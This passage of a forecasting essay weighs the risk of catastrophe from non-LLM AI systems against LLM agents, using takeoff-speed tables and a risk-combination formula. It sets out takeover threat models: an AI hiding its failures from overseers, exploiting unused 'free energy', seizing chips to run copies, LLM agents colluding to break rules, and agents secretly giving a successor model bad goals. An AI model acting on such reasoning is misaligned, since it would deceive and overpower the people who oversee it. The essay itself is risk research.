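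None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motives that training would reward equally well, and notes that some techniques can lead training to reward well-intentioned motives almost as well. RL can also teach good behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved a model's behaviour in other areas. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* and got the same result with one small open model, but much weaker results with others.

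### What carries over to a system without human text

The selection arithmetic carries over best to non-LLM systems because it doesn't involve language. A company that wants a general one will have to train it in many environments, and Ineffable plans to build simulated worlds for this purpose. If the toy model is right, such training will favour whatever general strategy the system can discover.

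The outcome of RL can depend on how likely each behaviour is at the start, and these starting probabilities carry over poorly from LLMs to other systems. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how a model's state before RL affects the result, including a rich-get-richer effect in which common tendencies grow fastest. An LLM begins RL having learned a wide range of human behaviour, much of it honest, and has also read about graders and AI training. A system without this background would have neither the honest habits nor the concept of a grader, so at first, like the CoastRunners boat, it could not scheme against its graders.

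This protection would probably not last. A system like MuZero predicts its reward at every step, so it plans using reward from the beginning, even though it does not model where the reward comes from. An AGI that could understand its surroundings would eventually work out that people and computers produce the reward. By then, the AGI might be too capable to retrain easily.

OpenAI's success with beneficial traits is less likely to transfer to a non-LLM system, because a model that has read millions of human conversations already has some notion of truthfulness for RL to strengthen. Byrnes's argument about brain-like AGI never depended on the o3 result, so that result should raise an estimate of the danger from a non-LLM system by a few percentage points at most. It should raise the estimate for LLMs more, because it suggests that they can lose the safety they got from imitation. Byrnes predicted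 this when he wrote that if LLMs ever become AGI, it will probably happen through changes that remove the reasons for their present good behaviour.

### A probability of unsafe goals

For a forecast, goals are unsafe if they would lead a system to try to take control from people given the chance, whether or not it would succeed. The chance of unsafe goals depends on takeoff speed, since slower progress gives developers time to see weaker systems misbehave and change the design. The table takes its probabilities for takeoff speed from the previous section, while the chances of unsafe goals are judgements.

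| Time from first impressive result to ASI | Probability | Chance of unsafe goals | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than three months | 15% | 75% | 11 points |
| Three months to two years | 40% | 55% | 22 points |
| More than two years | 45% | 35% | 16 points |

The total is about 49 percent. The top figure is below Byrnes's near-certainty because the system might take its goals from human requests, as LeCun's planner does, or have only limited goals, or the team that owns it might already have solved enough of the reward problem. The bottom figure is still high because extra time helps only if people can see the failures, and a system that has learned not to get caught would hide them.

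A reader who agrees with Byrnes might use 95, 85 and 75 percent instead, for a total of 82. Someone who thinks Pope's optimism extends to systems not trained on human text might use 40, 25 and 10 percent, for a total of about 20.

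## Judging whether it could take control

An AI with unsafe goals causes a catastrophe only if it overcomes the people, institutions and other AI systems that oppose it. A failed attempt may even make the world safer by alerting people to the danger. A non-LLM system's chance of success depends on how far ahead of its opponents it is and what it can use against them.

### Unused opportunities for power

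Byrnes takes the term "free energy" from Yudkowsky by way of Christiano. It means unused opportunities to gain power or influence. *Foom & Doom 1* gives examples such as profitable ventures that nobody has started, chips that nobody has secured or bid up, and people who are open to manipulation and have not learned to resist it.

The amount of free energy, meaning unexploited opportunities, depends on the abilities and motives of whoever is looking for it. A market may offer no easy profits to human traders but plenty to an ASI. An AI that doesn't care about people could also gain from threats that a decent AI would refuse to make.

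An AI that found enough free energy could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to overpower all others. It might not use that advantage to rule. Byrnes imagines an AI that secures every data centre on Earth against dangerous successors and then deletes itself. He still counts this as a decisive strategic advantage, because everything would have depended on one system's good intentions.

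One proposed safeguard is to spread weaker, safer AIs around the world first, so that they use up the "free energy", meaning the opportunities that a more powerful AI could exploit. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists this among the ways that safe AI could shorten the period of danger. Byrnes doubts that it would work. He argues that even if mediocre AGIs had been running everywhere for five years, a newly arrived ASI would still see opportunities they had missed, and could outbid or defeat them. He argues that an intermediate stage of genius-level AI would not help, because at least one of the steps in ability would still be big enough for the newcomer to overwhelm everything before it.

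Suppose, using invented numbers, that ASI is 10,000 times as capable, on some scale, as today's AI. If AI reaches that level in n equal steps, each new system is 10,000^(1/n) times as capable as the last, which is 100 times for two steps, 6.3 times for five and 1.6 times for twenty. Byrnes is probably right about two steps. With twenty, the older systems might win because there are more of them, but he thinks progress that gradual is implausible. He adds that power helps an AI gain more power, so a small lead could grow. But this also favours the defenders, since they would start with nearly all the world's chips and money.

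Christiano expects weaker versions to come first, so he thinks that by the time an AI could decisively overpower humanity, earlier systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. But he agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful AIs with bad goals were already running on a server farm. Much of his disagreement with Byrnes about control therefore comes from their different views on the speed of takeoff, and so on what would come before such a system.

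Safer AIs might also leave a lot of free energy unused even if they could use it. Governments may not trust an AI to secure their nuclear weapons, and voters may not accept a defence that is expensive or crosses borders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an AI that obeys people has to act within the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A rogue AI has no such limits, and it can attack whichever area is hardest to defend, while the defenders have to protect all of them.

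### Whether intelligence would be enough

Some of the most intelligent people who ever lived had little political power, and none of them took over the world, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence easily leads to control. But geniuses can't copy themselves, and the gap between a genius and an average person may be small compared with the gap between people and an ASI. Byrnes compares an ASI to a million fast, closely linked copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, which would be more like a country than a person. Countries with millions of educated people haven't taken over the world either, but they faced other countries with similar resources.

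Nobody can use data to settle whether an AI could take control, because nobody knows how much power each increase in intelligence brings. A takeover might also require a particular mix of abilities. An AI could be far better than people at science and still misjudge how a government would react.

Sceptics argue that one general system is unlikely to have the whole mix. They point out that the best triathlete in the world would lose a relay against a champion swimmer, a champion cyclist and a champion runner. If AI works the same way, specialised systems will beat a general one in each field that matters. The same sceptics note that hardly any human is outstanding at everything. Suppose that a takeover required an agent to be among the best 0.1 percent in eight fields, such as strategy, engineering and running large organisations. If ability in each field were independent of the others, the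 chance of one agent qualifying would be

0.001⁸ = 10⁻²⁴.

If the abilities always came together, the chance would be 0.001, so the estimate depends heavily on how closely they are related. In general-purpose AI they seem to be closely related. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, whereas a person usually improves in a few areas at a time. Companies will also want AI that can plan, manage people and run large organisations, so they will train it in many of the skills a takeover would need.

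The relay comparison is even weaker when applied to brain-like AGI. Byrnes points out that people can learn industrial design without needing a special kind of brain. Copies of one AGI could likewise learn different specialities and form their own relay team. The comparison works better when applied to a system like LeCun's, which might plan a robot's movements very well but never learn to negotiate.

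Another objection is that intelligence can't replace experiments. In physics, exact calculations often become impossible for systems of more than a few atoms, so researchers use approximations and then test them. A plan for defeating humanity would involve far more unknowns. If the AI had to learn by trial and error, it would need time and make mistakes, and people might notice. The objection is convincing against stories in which an AI works out a perfect plan in an afternoon, but less so against an AI that takes its time and relies mostly on things people already know how to do.

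An isolated project would also begin without factories, allies or much money. People who deliberately released a rogue AI would have far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing them, and attackers don't usually win wars against such odds. But a capable AI could acquire resources, and some people would help it, knowingly or not. The defenders' greater resources would also be of little use until they realised they had an opponent.

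### Failed attempts as warnings

Some sceptics are reassured by the idea that weaker AIs would try to take control first. If the first hundred AIs to try all fail, the world gets a hundred warnings. People would respond with regulation, monitoring and safety research, making each later attempt harder. An AI might even try early, while its chances were still poor, if it expected a stronger rival to overtake it soon.

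A common reply is that a failed attempt only postpones the problem, since somebody will build a stronger AI later. The sceptics answer that what happens in the meantime can change the outcome. For example, if every new rogue AI faces a thousand equally capable safe ones, making all of them more capable gives the rogue no advantage.

This answer makes sense for a technology that develops in public over many generations. It offers much less protection against a brain in a box, which might be the first system of its kind, with no weaker predecessors to serve as a warning. The LLM incidents of 2026 were warnings about AI in general, but rules for large LLM companies might not cover a small group using another method. If development follows one of the slower routes described earlier, non-LLM systems could also produce warnings.

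### Arriving in a world full of LLM agents

In 2025 Byrnes expected ASI to arrive in a world much like the one he was writing in, with cheaper and better LLMs that people took for granted. LLM agents can now do substantial security work, so a new ASI might find fewer unexploited opportunities than he imagined.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that if the strongest AI could cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. This general argument for defence assumes that the second-strongest AI is not far behind, so it works poorly if a new paradigm suddenly produces a system far ahead of every LLM.

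Project Glasswing is the largest practical test of AI defence so far. Anthropic started it in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined in June.

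Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By late May it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public record again in November, and its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which 217 (about 0.6 percent) were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

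These figures understate the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Companies can fix their own code quickly. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Open-source projects are also getting help from a coalition called Athena, which had produced more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

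Outsiders can't work out the true total. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. A known flaw can still be exploited until somebody fixes it and users install the fix, so a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to any AI that obtained it.

Formal verification goes further than patching because it proves mathematically that a program has some property. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

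The proofs cover very little of what a defender would need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 small test programs that use the libraries. Each proof shows that a program will finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input under 64 megabytes, assuming a simplified model of one type of processor running Linux. A library whose test programs are proven safe could still give wrong answers, or fail when another program uses it differently. Proofs about software also don't stop an AI from earning money, making allies or deceiving the people who hold the passwords.

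LLM agents could also watch for suspicious activity and compete for resources. If companies want every available chip for their own agents, a newcomer has to pay more for computing power, and owners have a stronger reason to guard their chips. Monitoring is less promising against a project that rents only a few chips. Byrnes also sees a dilemma in publicizing the new method, because other groups will copy it and shorten the time available, but the public can't prepare if it stays secret. General precautions such as secure software partly avoid this dilemma, because they are useful even against an opponent nobody has identified.

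### What the same world offers an attacker

The LLM boom has also greatly increased the number of AI chips in the world. A cluster of 150,000 H100s, the size given earlier for Greenblatt's inefficient first AGI, can do about 6 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. If a human-level system needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, which Byrnes considers a conservative upper limit, the cluster could run 600,000 copies. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵, it could run 60,000. Either would be a huge increase for a project that began with ten chips. A system that needs less computing can run more copies on each chip it gains.

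Automation increases what an AI could control by taking over a company's computers. If agents rather than human staff do most of the company's work, the AI might also gain a workforce.

The defenders may be unreliable too. Many organisations use the same few models, so a weakness in one model could affect thousands of organisations at once. OpenAI's agents cooperated to break the company's rules in July 2026, so such agents might not always side with people against another AI. Defenders strong enough to stop an ASI might also be strong enough to take control themselves. Relying on them would partly trade risk from non-LLM systems for risk from LLMs.

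Good defences might also prevent a sudden defeat but not a slow one. A country could protect its power grid from every attack and still lose its independence to an AI that controlled a much larger and faster-growing industrial base elsewhere.

On balance, strong LLM agents probably help the defence when the newcomer is only somewhat ahead, since millions of agents can make up for a modest difference in ability. If the newcomer is far ahead, it may gain more from the agents' chips and access than it loses from their resistance.

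### Surviving without people

An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, and nobody would make new chips for it. If it wanted to survive, it would have good reason to keep people alive. Byrnes accepts that an AI is more likely to have long-term goals that require its own survival than to want a murder-suicide.

One answer is that the AI could gain influence gradually while people spent decades building more chips and robots, then turn on people once it no longer needed them. But Byrnes expects AGIs to be able to survive without humans almost as soon as they exist, after very little preparation, and to rebuild industry from what was left. He believes there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. He also expects robots to be a small obstacle, because remotely operated ones are already cheap and capable and lack only a mind that can learn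 to use them.

He has a large number of chips in mind. At 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 100 million copies would need about 25 million H100s, which would draw roughly 17.5 gigawatts, the output of about 17 large nuclear reactors. At 10¹⁵, they would need ten times as many chips and ten times as much power. At the lower figure, a group of a thousand copies could keep running on 250 chips and about 175 kilowatts, and a modest solar installation with batteries could supply that much power.

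Electricity is therefore not a decisive objection, at least for a small group of copies, but replacing the chips would be harder. Chip factories need extremely pure materials and specialised machines from suppliers around the world, who in turn depend on other suppliers. Before their chips wore out, the surviving copies would have to rebuild enough of this network to make new ones, using whatever robots they had. An ASI might find a simpler way to make adequate computers, but Byrnes's claim that it would need very little preparation is a guess about technology that nobody has built.

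Byrnes says this question has little effect on his view, and it matters even less for loss of control than for extinction. An AI that needed human workers could take control and keep them working. But its need for them would give them some power over it, because they could refuse to run the power stations and factories. Refusing would be most useful early on, if enough of them understood what was happening and could act together.

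### A probability of taking control

This section estimates the chance that a non-LLM ASI with unsafe goals takes control from people and keeps it. The previous section's figures imply that takeoff lasts less than three months in 23 percent of the cases with unsafe goals, three months to two years in 45 percent, and longer in 32 percent. The chances of success in the table are judgements.

| Time from first impressive result to ASI | Share of unsafe cases | Chance of taking control | Contribution |
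|---|---|---|---|
| Less than three months | 23% | 70% | 16 points |
| Three months to two years | 45% | 45% | 20 points |
| More than two years | 32% | 30% | 10 points |

The total is about 46 percent. A takeover may require experiments, factories or political judgement that even an ASI can't acquire quickly, which limits the top figure. The bottom figure is not lower because several groups would probably have similar systems by then, and if the design tends to produce unsafe goals, the rival systems might share them.

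A reader who accepts Byrnes's argument about free energy might use 95, 90 and 80 percent, which gives 88 percent overall. A reader who thinks specialised defenders would usually win might use 25, 10 and 3 percent, which gives 11 percent overall. Some sceptics give much lower figures. One puts the yearly chance of human extinction over the next decade at about one in a million, but that estimate also accounts for the chance that no such AI arrives by then, and it excludes a loss of control that people survive.

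## Combining the judgements into one probability

Two numbers are enough to combine the routes. L is the probability that LLM agents cause a catastrophe within some chosen period. N is the probability that a non-LLM system causes one in the same period, given that LLM agents do not. The total is

L + (1 − L)·N,

and the non-LLM share of the total is

(1 − L)·N / [L + (1 − L)·N].

"Catastrophe" here means that people permanently lose control, whether or not they survive. The factor 1 − L appears because a brain in a box can't take control from people if LLM agents have already taken over.

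Suppose N is 0.20. Cutting L from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers the total from 0.44 to 0.28, while the non-LLM part rises from 0.14 to 0.18. The total falls by 16 percentage points rather than 20 because, in general, a fraction N of any reduction in L is added to non-LLM risk. If N were 0.86, the same cut would lower the total by less than 3 points. An LLM slowdown that made this cut would leave the total at 0.44 only if it also raised N from 0.20 to 0.38, for instance by sending money and researchers to other methods.

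People usually estimate the risk from each route as if the other didn't exist, which affects how the total is divided between them. Suppose LLM agents alone would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.30, non-LLM systems alone would cause one with probability 0.20, and the two are independent. In 6 percent of cases, each would cause a catastrophe if the other didn't do so first. The total probability is 0.44 in any order, but the non-LLM share of it is 32 percent if LLM agents always come first and 45 percent if they always come second. Someone who expects a non-LLM system soon should therefore subtract part of that 6 percent from L.

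### Building N from its parts

N depends on whether a non-LLM system arrives, whether its goals are unsafe, and whether it takes control. Takeoff speed affects the last two, so the calculation has to treat each speed separately:

N = A × (p₁g₁c₁ + p₂g₂c₂ + p₃g₃c₃).

A is the probability that a non-LLM system reaches ASI within the period. For each of the three takeoff speeds, p is the probability of that speed, g is the chance of unsafe goals, and c is the chance that an unsafe system takes control. With the figures from the earlier sections, the bracket is

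(0.15 × 0.75 × 0.70) + (0.40 × 0.55 × 0.45) + (0.45 × 0.35 × 0.30) ≈ 0.225.

The starting range for the probability of a non-LLM AGI within ten years was 10 to 25 percent. If ASI followed within that period, the risk of catastrophe from non-LLM systems (N) would be 2 to 6 percent. With the risk from LLMs (L) at 10 percent, the total would be 12 to 15 percent, and non-LLM systems would account for a sixth to a third of it.

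Over a longer period, non-LLM systems could account for a larger share of the risk. By 2100, A might be 0.80, which makes N 0.18. Even if L also rose to 0.15, the total would be 30 percent, and half of it would come from non-LLM systems. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every technical question and still disagree about which route carries more risk, because one is considering the next decade and the other the century.

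N covers only one chain of events. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Joseph Carlsmith built a similar chain from six claims and put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six were true at about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. He treated the figure as roughly the whole risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI, which a commenter questioned. The same doubt applies to N, because a non-LLM system might take control without ever becoming an ASI, for example by working with people who thought they were using it. N is therefore somewhat too low as an estimate of the risk from the whole non-LLM route.

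### Three profiles

The profiles in the table are illustrations and don't belong to any particular person. All three run to 2100.

| Profile | L | Arrival | Unsafe goals | Takes control | N | Total | Non-LLM share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM plateau | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 94% |
| Continuous progress | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Split view | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 82% |

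The first forecaster thinks LLMs lack something essential, and that the first AI to have it will arrive suddenly and won't care about people. The second expects LLMs to keep improving until they do most AI research. This forecaster thinks other methods may then never matter much, and that if they do, they will arrive gradually, when there is already plenty of capable AI to defend the world. The third shares the first forecaster's doubts about LLMs but is much less sure about what comes after them.

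The second and third forecasters have almost the same P(doom), 30 and 28 percent, but they fear different things, which the totals alone would not show. The first and third both put most of the risk on non-LLM systems, yet one's total is three times the other's. A forecaster could put 99 percent of the risk on non-LLM systems and still consider the total risk negligible.

### Which input matters most

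The next table starts from the split view and changes one input at a time. For unsafe goals and taking control, the ends of each range are the figures from earlier sections that a sceptic and a reader who agrees with Byrnes might use. The ranges for L and arrival are judgements. In the last row, every takeoff has the same speed, and the chances of unsafe goals and of taking control are those given earlier for that speed.

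| Input | Range | Total | Non-LLM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.02 to 0.30 | 26% to 47% | 92% to 36% |
| Arrival | 0.40 to 0.95 | 16% to 32% | 70% to 84% |
| Unsafe goals | 0.20 to 0.82 | 13% to 36% | 60% to 86% |
| Taking control | 0.11 to 0.88 | 10% to 45% | 50% to 89% |
| Takeoff speed | over two years to under three months | 13% to 45% | 61% to 89% |

The total depends most on whether an unsafe system could take control, and almost as much on takeoff speed. The share depends most on L. Arrival has the smallest effect on the total over a period this long, because even a doubtful forecaster thinks a new method fairly likely by 2100, though it gets most of the attention in arguments about new paradigms. Arrival would matter much more over ten years, since reasonable values of A then run from 0.05 to 0.40, an eightfold range.

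These rankings depend on the ranges. N is a product, so doubling any factor doubles N, and the factor that matters most is the one people are most uncertain about, relative to its size. A reader who is confident that an unsafe ASI would win can ignore that row and concentrate on goals.

### How success with LLMs changes N

L and N also affect each other. Strong LLM agents could lower N by securing software or helping researchers make later systems safe, or they could raise it by finding the new method sooner. A forecaster's reaction to news about LLMs should depend on which effect is larger.

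In the next table, LLM agents have a 60 percent chance of becoming strong and a 40 percent chance of staying limited. L is 0.20 if they become strong and 0.02 if they don't. The rows differ only in how strong agents affect N.

| Main effect of strong agents | Total if agents become strong | Total if agents stay limited | Total before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (N is 0.10 with strong agents, 0.30 with limited ones) | 28% | 31% | 29% |
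| Discovery (N is 0.30 with strong agents, 0.10 with limited ones) | 44% | 12% | 31% |

Both forecasters start with a total probability of about 30 percent. If they then learn that LLM agents will stay limited, the one who expected defence should raise that total slightly, while the one who expected discovery should cut it by more than half.

*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* gives a reason to take discovery seriously. It argues that LLMs could produce a different kind of AI that generalises well, even if AI is the only field in which they can do conceptually new research. This could happen even if, as critics often say, deep learning generalises badly and LLMs that are excellent at mathematics and AI research will not become excellent at everything.

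A new method might also arrive without much help from LLM agents. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander predicts that if larger LLMs stop giving better results, the big laboratories will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have until one works. Progress would then continue from where LLMs left off. On this view, an LLM plateau would make the next paradigm arrive sooner, and the new system would start out in some of the world's largest data centres instead of a basement.

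Strong LLM agents seem more likely to raise N over the next decade and to lower it over the century. An earlier section suggested that the chance of a non-LLM system arriving within ten years might be 30 percent if agents learn to do original research and 10 percent if they don't. Defence would then have to remove two-thirds of the danger from each arrival just to cancel the effect of faster discovery. By 2100, the two chances might be 90 and 70 percent, and defence would have to remove less than a quarter of the danger.

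The political reaction to LLMs could matter as much as either effect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at from 7 percent under the most ambitious plan to 75 percent if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. If alarming but survivable LLM incidents moved the world towards the better plans, they could lower N as well as L, provided the new rules also covered projects that don't use LLMs.

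### Who gets the blame for a discovery

If LLM agents discover a new paradigm that leads to a catastrophe, forecasters may count the catastrophe under both routes or neither. To avoid this, they can count it under the first system that people could no longer correct, stop or replace, and use the sorting rule from the second section to decide whether that system was an LLM. Three cases show how this works.

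- People direct LLM agents to look for a new learning method, then build a system with it, and that system takes control. This is a non-LLM catastrophe, even if the agents did all the research.
- LLM agents escape human control and later build a brain-like successor. This is an LLM catastrophe, because people had already lost by the time the successor existed.
- LLM agents inside a company secretly give the company's next model bad goals, which Greenblatt describes as one way a takeover could happen. If the next model is a non-LLM system and people could still have stopped the agents, the catastrophe counts as non-LLM.

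The last case is hard to classify because better control of the LLM agents would have prevented it. Forecasters can therefore record how much of N depends on LLM agents. In the split view, suppose 0.10 of the 0.24 comes from methods agents discover or goals they plant. Someone who blamed the agents would move that part to the LLM side. The total would stay at 28 percent, but the non-LLM share would fall from 82 to 48 percent.

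A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* points out that an estimate of any specific risk depends on how its author defines that risk. A narrow definition moves some of the risk into another category and makes the original risk look smaller. The commenter advises publishing the overall figure as well.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Byrnes complained about the mistake of assuming that an LLM plateau would make us safe. This amounts to lowering L and setting N to zero, which in the split view gives 5 percent instead of the correct 28 percent. He wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he would be slightly less worried if he thought LLMs could transform the world by themselves.

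A plateau would still make a difference. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed experts about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant.

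The 2 percent covers every kind of AI that anyone might build over the following seventy years. An expert who gives that answer therefore can't consistently give the non-LLM route more than 2 percent, at least for a catastrophe that kills so many people. That limit is far below the split view's 24 percent, although N also includes takeovers that most people survive. The medians don't show whether the experts considered non-LLM systems and dismissed them, or imagined a future with only LLMs, as Byrnes suspects many people do.

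Another error is to add L and N, which counts some catastrophes twice. If L is 0.30 and N is 0.20, the sum is 0.50, but the correct total is 0.44. The mistake is easy to miss when both numbers are small, but if L is 0.50 and N is 0.86, the sum is 1.36, and a probability can't exceed 1.

Multiplying average probabilities can cause a much larger error. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two pictures of the world. In one, intelligence has a simple core, and the chances of arrival, unsafe goals and taking control are each 95 percent. In the other, they are 30, 20 and 10 percent. The averages are 62.5, 57.5 and 52.5 percent, and multiplying them gives 19 percent. But N is 86 percent in the first picture and 0.6 percent in the second, so the correct probability is the average of those two, 43 percent.

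Splitting the calculation by takeoff speed, as in the formula for N, captures only a little of this dependence. Multiplying plain averages in that formula would give 0.206 instead of 0.225. A reader torn between Byrnes's picture and a sceptic's would therefore do better to calculate N separately for each and average the results. The answer will then depend mostly on how likely the reader thinks it is that Byrnes is right about the simple core, and much less on the exact figures within his picture.

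### Comparing published figures

Published P(doom) figures often concern different events. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) uses "x-risk" only for human extinction. Greenblatt's figures are for takeover, which people might survive. He has guessed that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 40 percent chance of takeover would mean roughly a 10 percent chance of extinction, so two people quoting those numbers might actually agree.

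The probability can depend more on the choice of event than on the choice of expert. One panel gave between 2 and 10 percent for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

Confusing time spans causes just as much trouble. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that P(doom) figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her example is Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade, which she restates as a chance of destruction by 2030, shortening ten years to about four. At a constant yearly risk, 10 percent over ten years is about 4 percent over four years and 54 percent by 2100. Her complaint about data is fair, and it applies to every probability in the tables above. But people can still use the numbers to find where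 they disagree, as long as the event and the period are stated.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates, many of them without a time span. The lowest is Geoffrey Hinton's, at 10 to 20 percent, and the highest is Roman Yampolskiy's, at 99.9 percent. Paul Christiano's is 46 percent.

When Shapira asked Byrnes for his P(doom) in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* in August 2025, Byrnes said "90% or something" and admitted that he had more or less made the number up. He said he meant the risk from AI in his lifetime, not from LLMs in the following year. He also complained that P(doom) had become a tribal marker, out of proportion to its usefulness for making decisions. In early 2026 he reluctantly picked 90 percent again, with caveats.

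He has not divided the 90 percent between the two routes, but the formula limits what he could consistently believe. If his L were 5 percent, his N would have to be about 89 percent, and the non-LLM share would be 94 percent. If his L were 20 percent, his N would still have to be about 88 percent, but the non-LLM share would drop to 78 percent. His L may not be negligible on the definition used here, since he told Shapira that LLMs could perhaps keep humans as slaves, which would certainly be a loss of control.

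Barten gave no figures, so nobody can work out his share or his total. Christiano also gave no number when he warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Greenblatt comes closest to separating the routes. In Dwarkesh's August 2026 interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*, he put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40 percent across all scenarios. A year earlier, in his comment on Byrnes's essay, he guessed that if AGI arrived before 2035, there was a 65 percent chance that LLMs would be the main method behind it, or at least behind the full automation of AI research. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that scaling up LLMs would also be basically what produced ASI.

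The gap between 65% and 30% suggests that he takes seriously a future in which LLMs automate AI research and a rather different kind of system then becomes superintelligent. The counting rule would assign some of the risk from that future to non-LLM systems. But his percentages are about which method arrives, so they can't be applied directly to his takeover figure unless both kinds of system are equally dangerous. He also might draw the line between an LLM and its successor in a different place from the sorting rule.

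In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira puts his own P(doom) at 50 percent and his "P(Foom)", the chance of a sudden jump to superintelligence, at 10 percent. P(Foom) separates takeoffs by speed, not by whether the system is an LLM, since an LLM could in principle improve suddenly and a non-LLM system could improve slowly.

The surveys are even less helpful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest survey with published results, conducted in late 2023 among 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. On a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit, the median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very large numbers.

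The answer also depends heavily on who replies. The audience of a public event at Harvard answered almost the same question, and their median answer before the event was around 50 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to the kind of people who attend such events, and partly to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress. The researchers' figures are quite old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

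Discussion doesn't seem to bring the two sides together easily. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* compared 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent.

None of these forecasters or surveys gives separate probabilities of catastrophe for LLM agents and non-LLM systems. Both must be small for the sceptics, since neither L nor (1 − L)·N can exceed their total of 0.12 percent. The worried group's 20 percent could be almost all LLM risk, almost all non-LLM risk, or anything in between.

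## Using the estimate in research and policy, and revising it

The non-LLM share matters most to people dividing limited effort between the two routes. In the previous section, the forecaster who expects continuous progress and the one with the split view had almost the same P(doom), 30 and 28 percent. The first put L at 0.25 and N at 0.06, so halving L would cut the total by 12 percentage points and halving N would cut it by 2. The second put L at 0.05 and N at 0.24, so halving L would cut the total by 2 points and halving N would cut it by 11. The two forecasters should therefore fund different research and support different laws.

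Some measures, such as making software more secure, are worthwhile whatever share of the risk comes from systems that are not large language models. Byrnes also suggests that governments announce that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, which would help whichever kind of AI they were building.

### Rules that count computation

Most proposals for controlling AI start with hardware. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) explains that this is because frontier AI needs a lot of computing power, and chips are physical objects that governments can find, count and restrict access to. This works for LLMs, but a project with ten chips needs too little computing power for anyone to notice.

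Existing thresholds are far above that level. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The earlier forecast gave a 50% chance that the first non-LLM AGI would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a rule like California's would have at least a 50% chance of not covering it. Such a rule may not cover many LLMs either. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports his remarks in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

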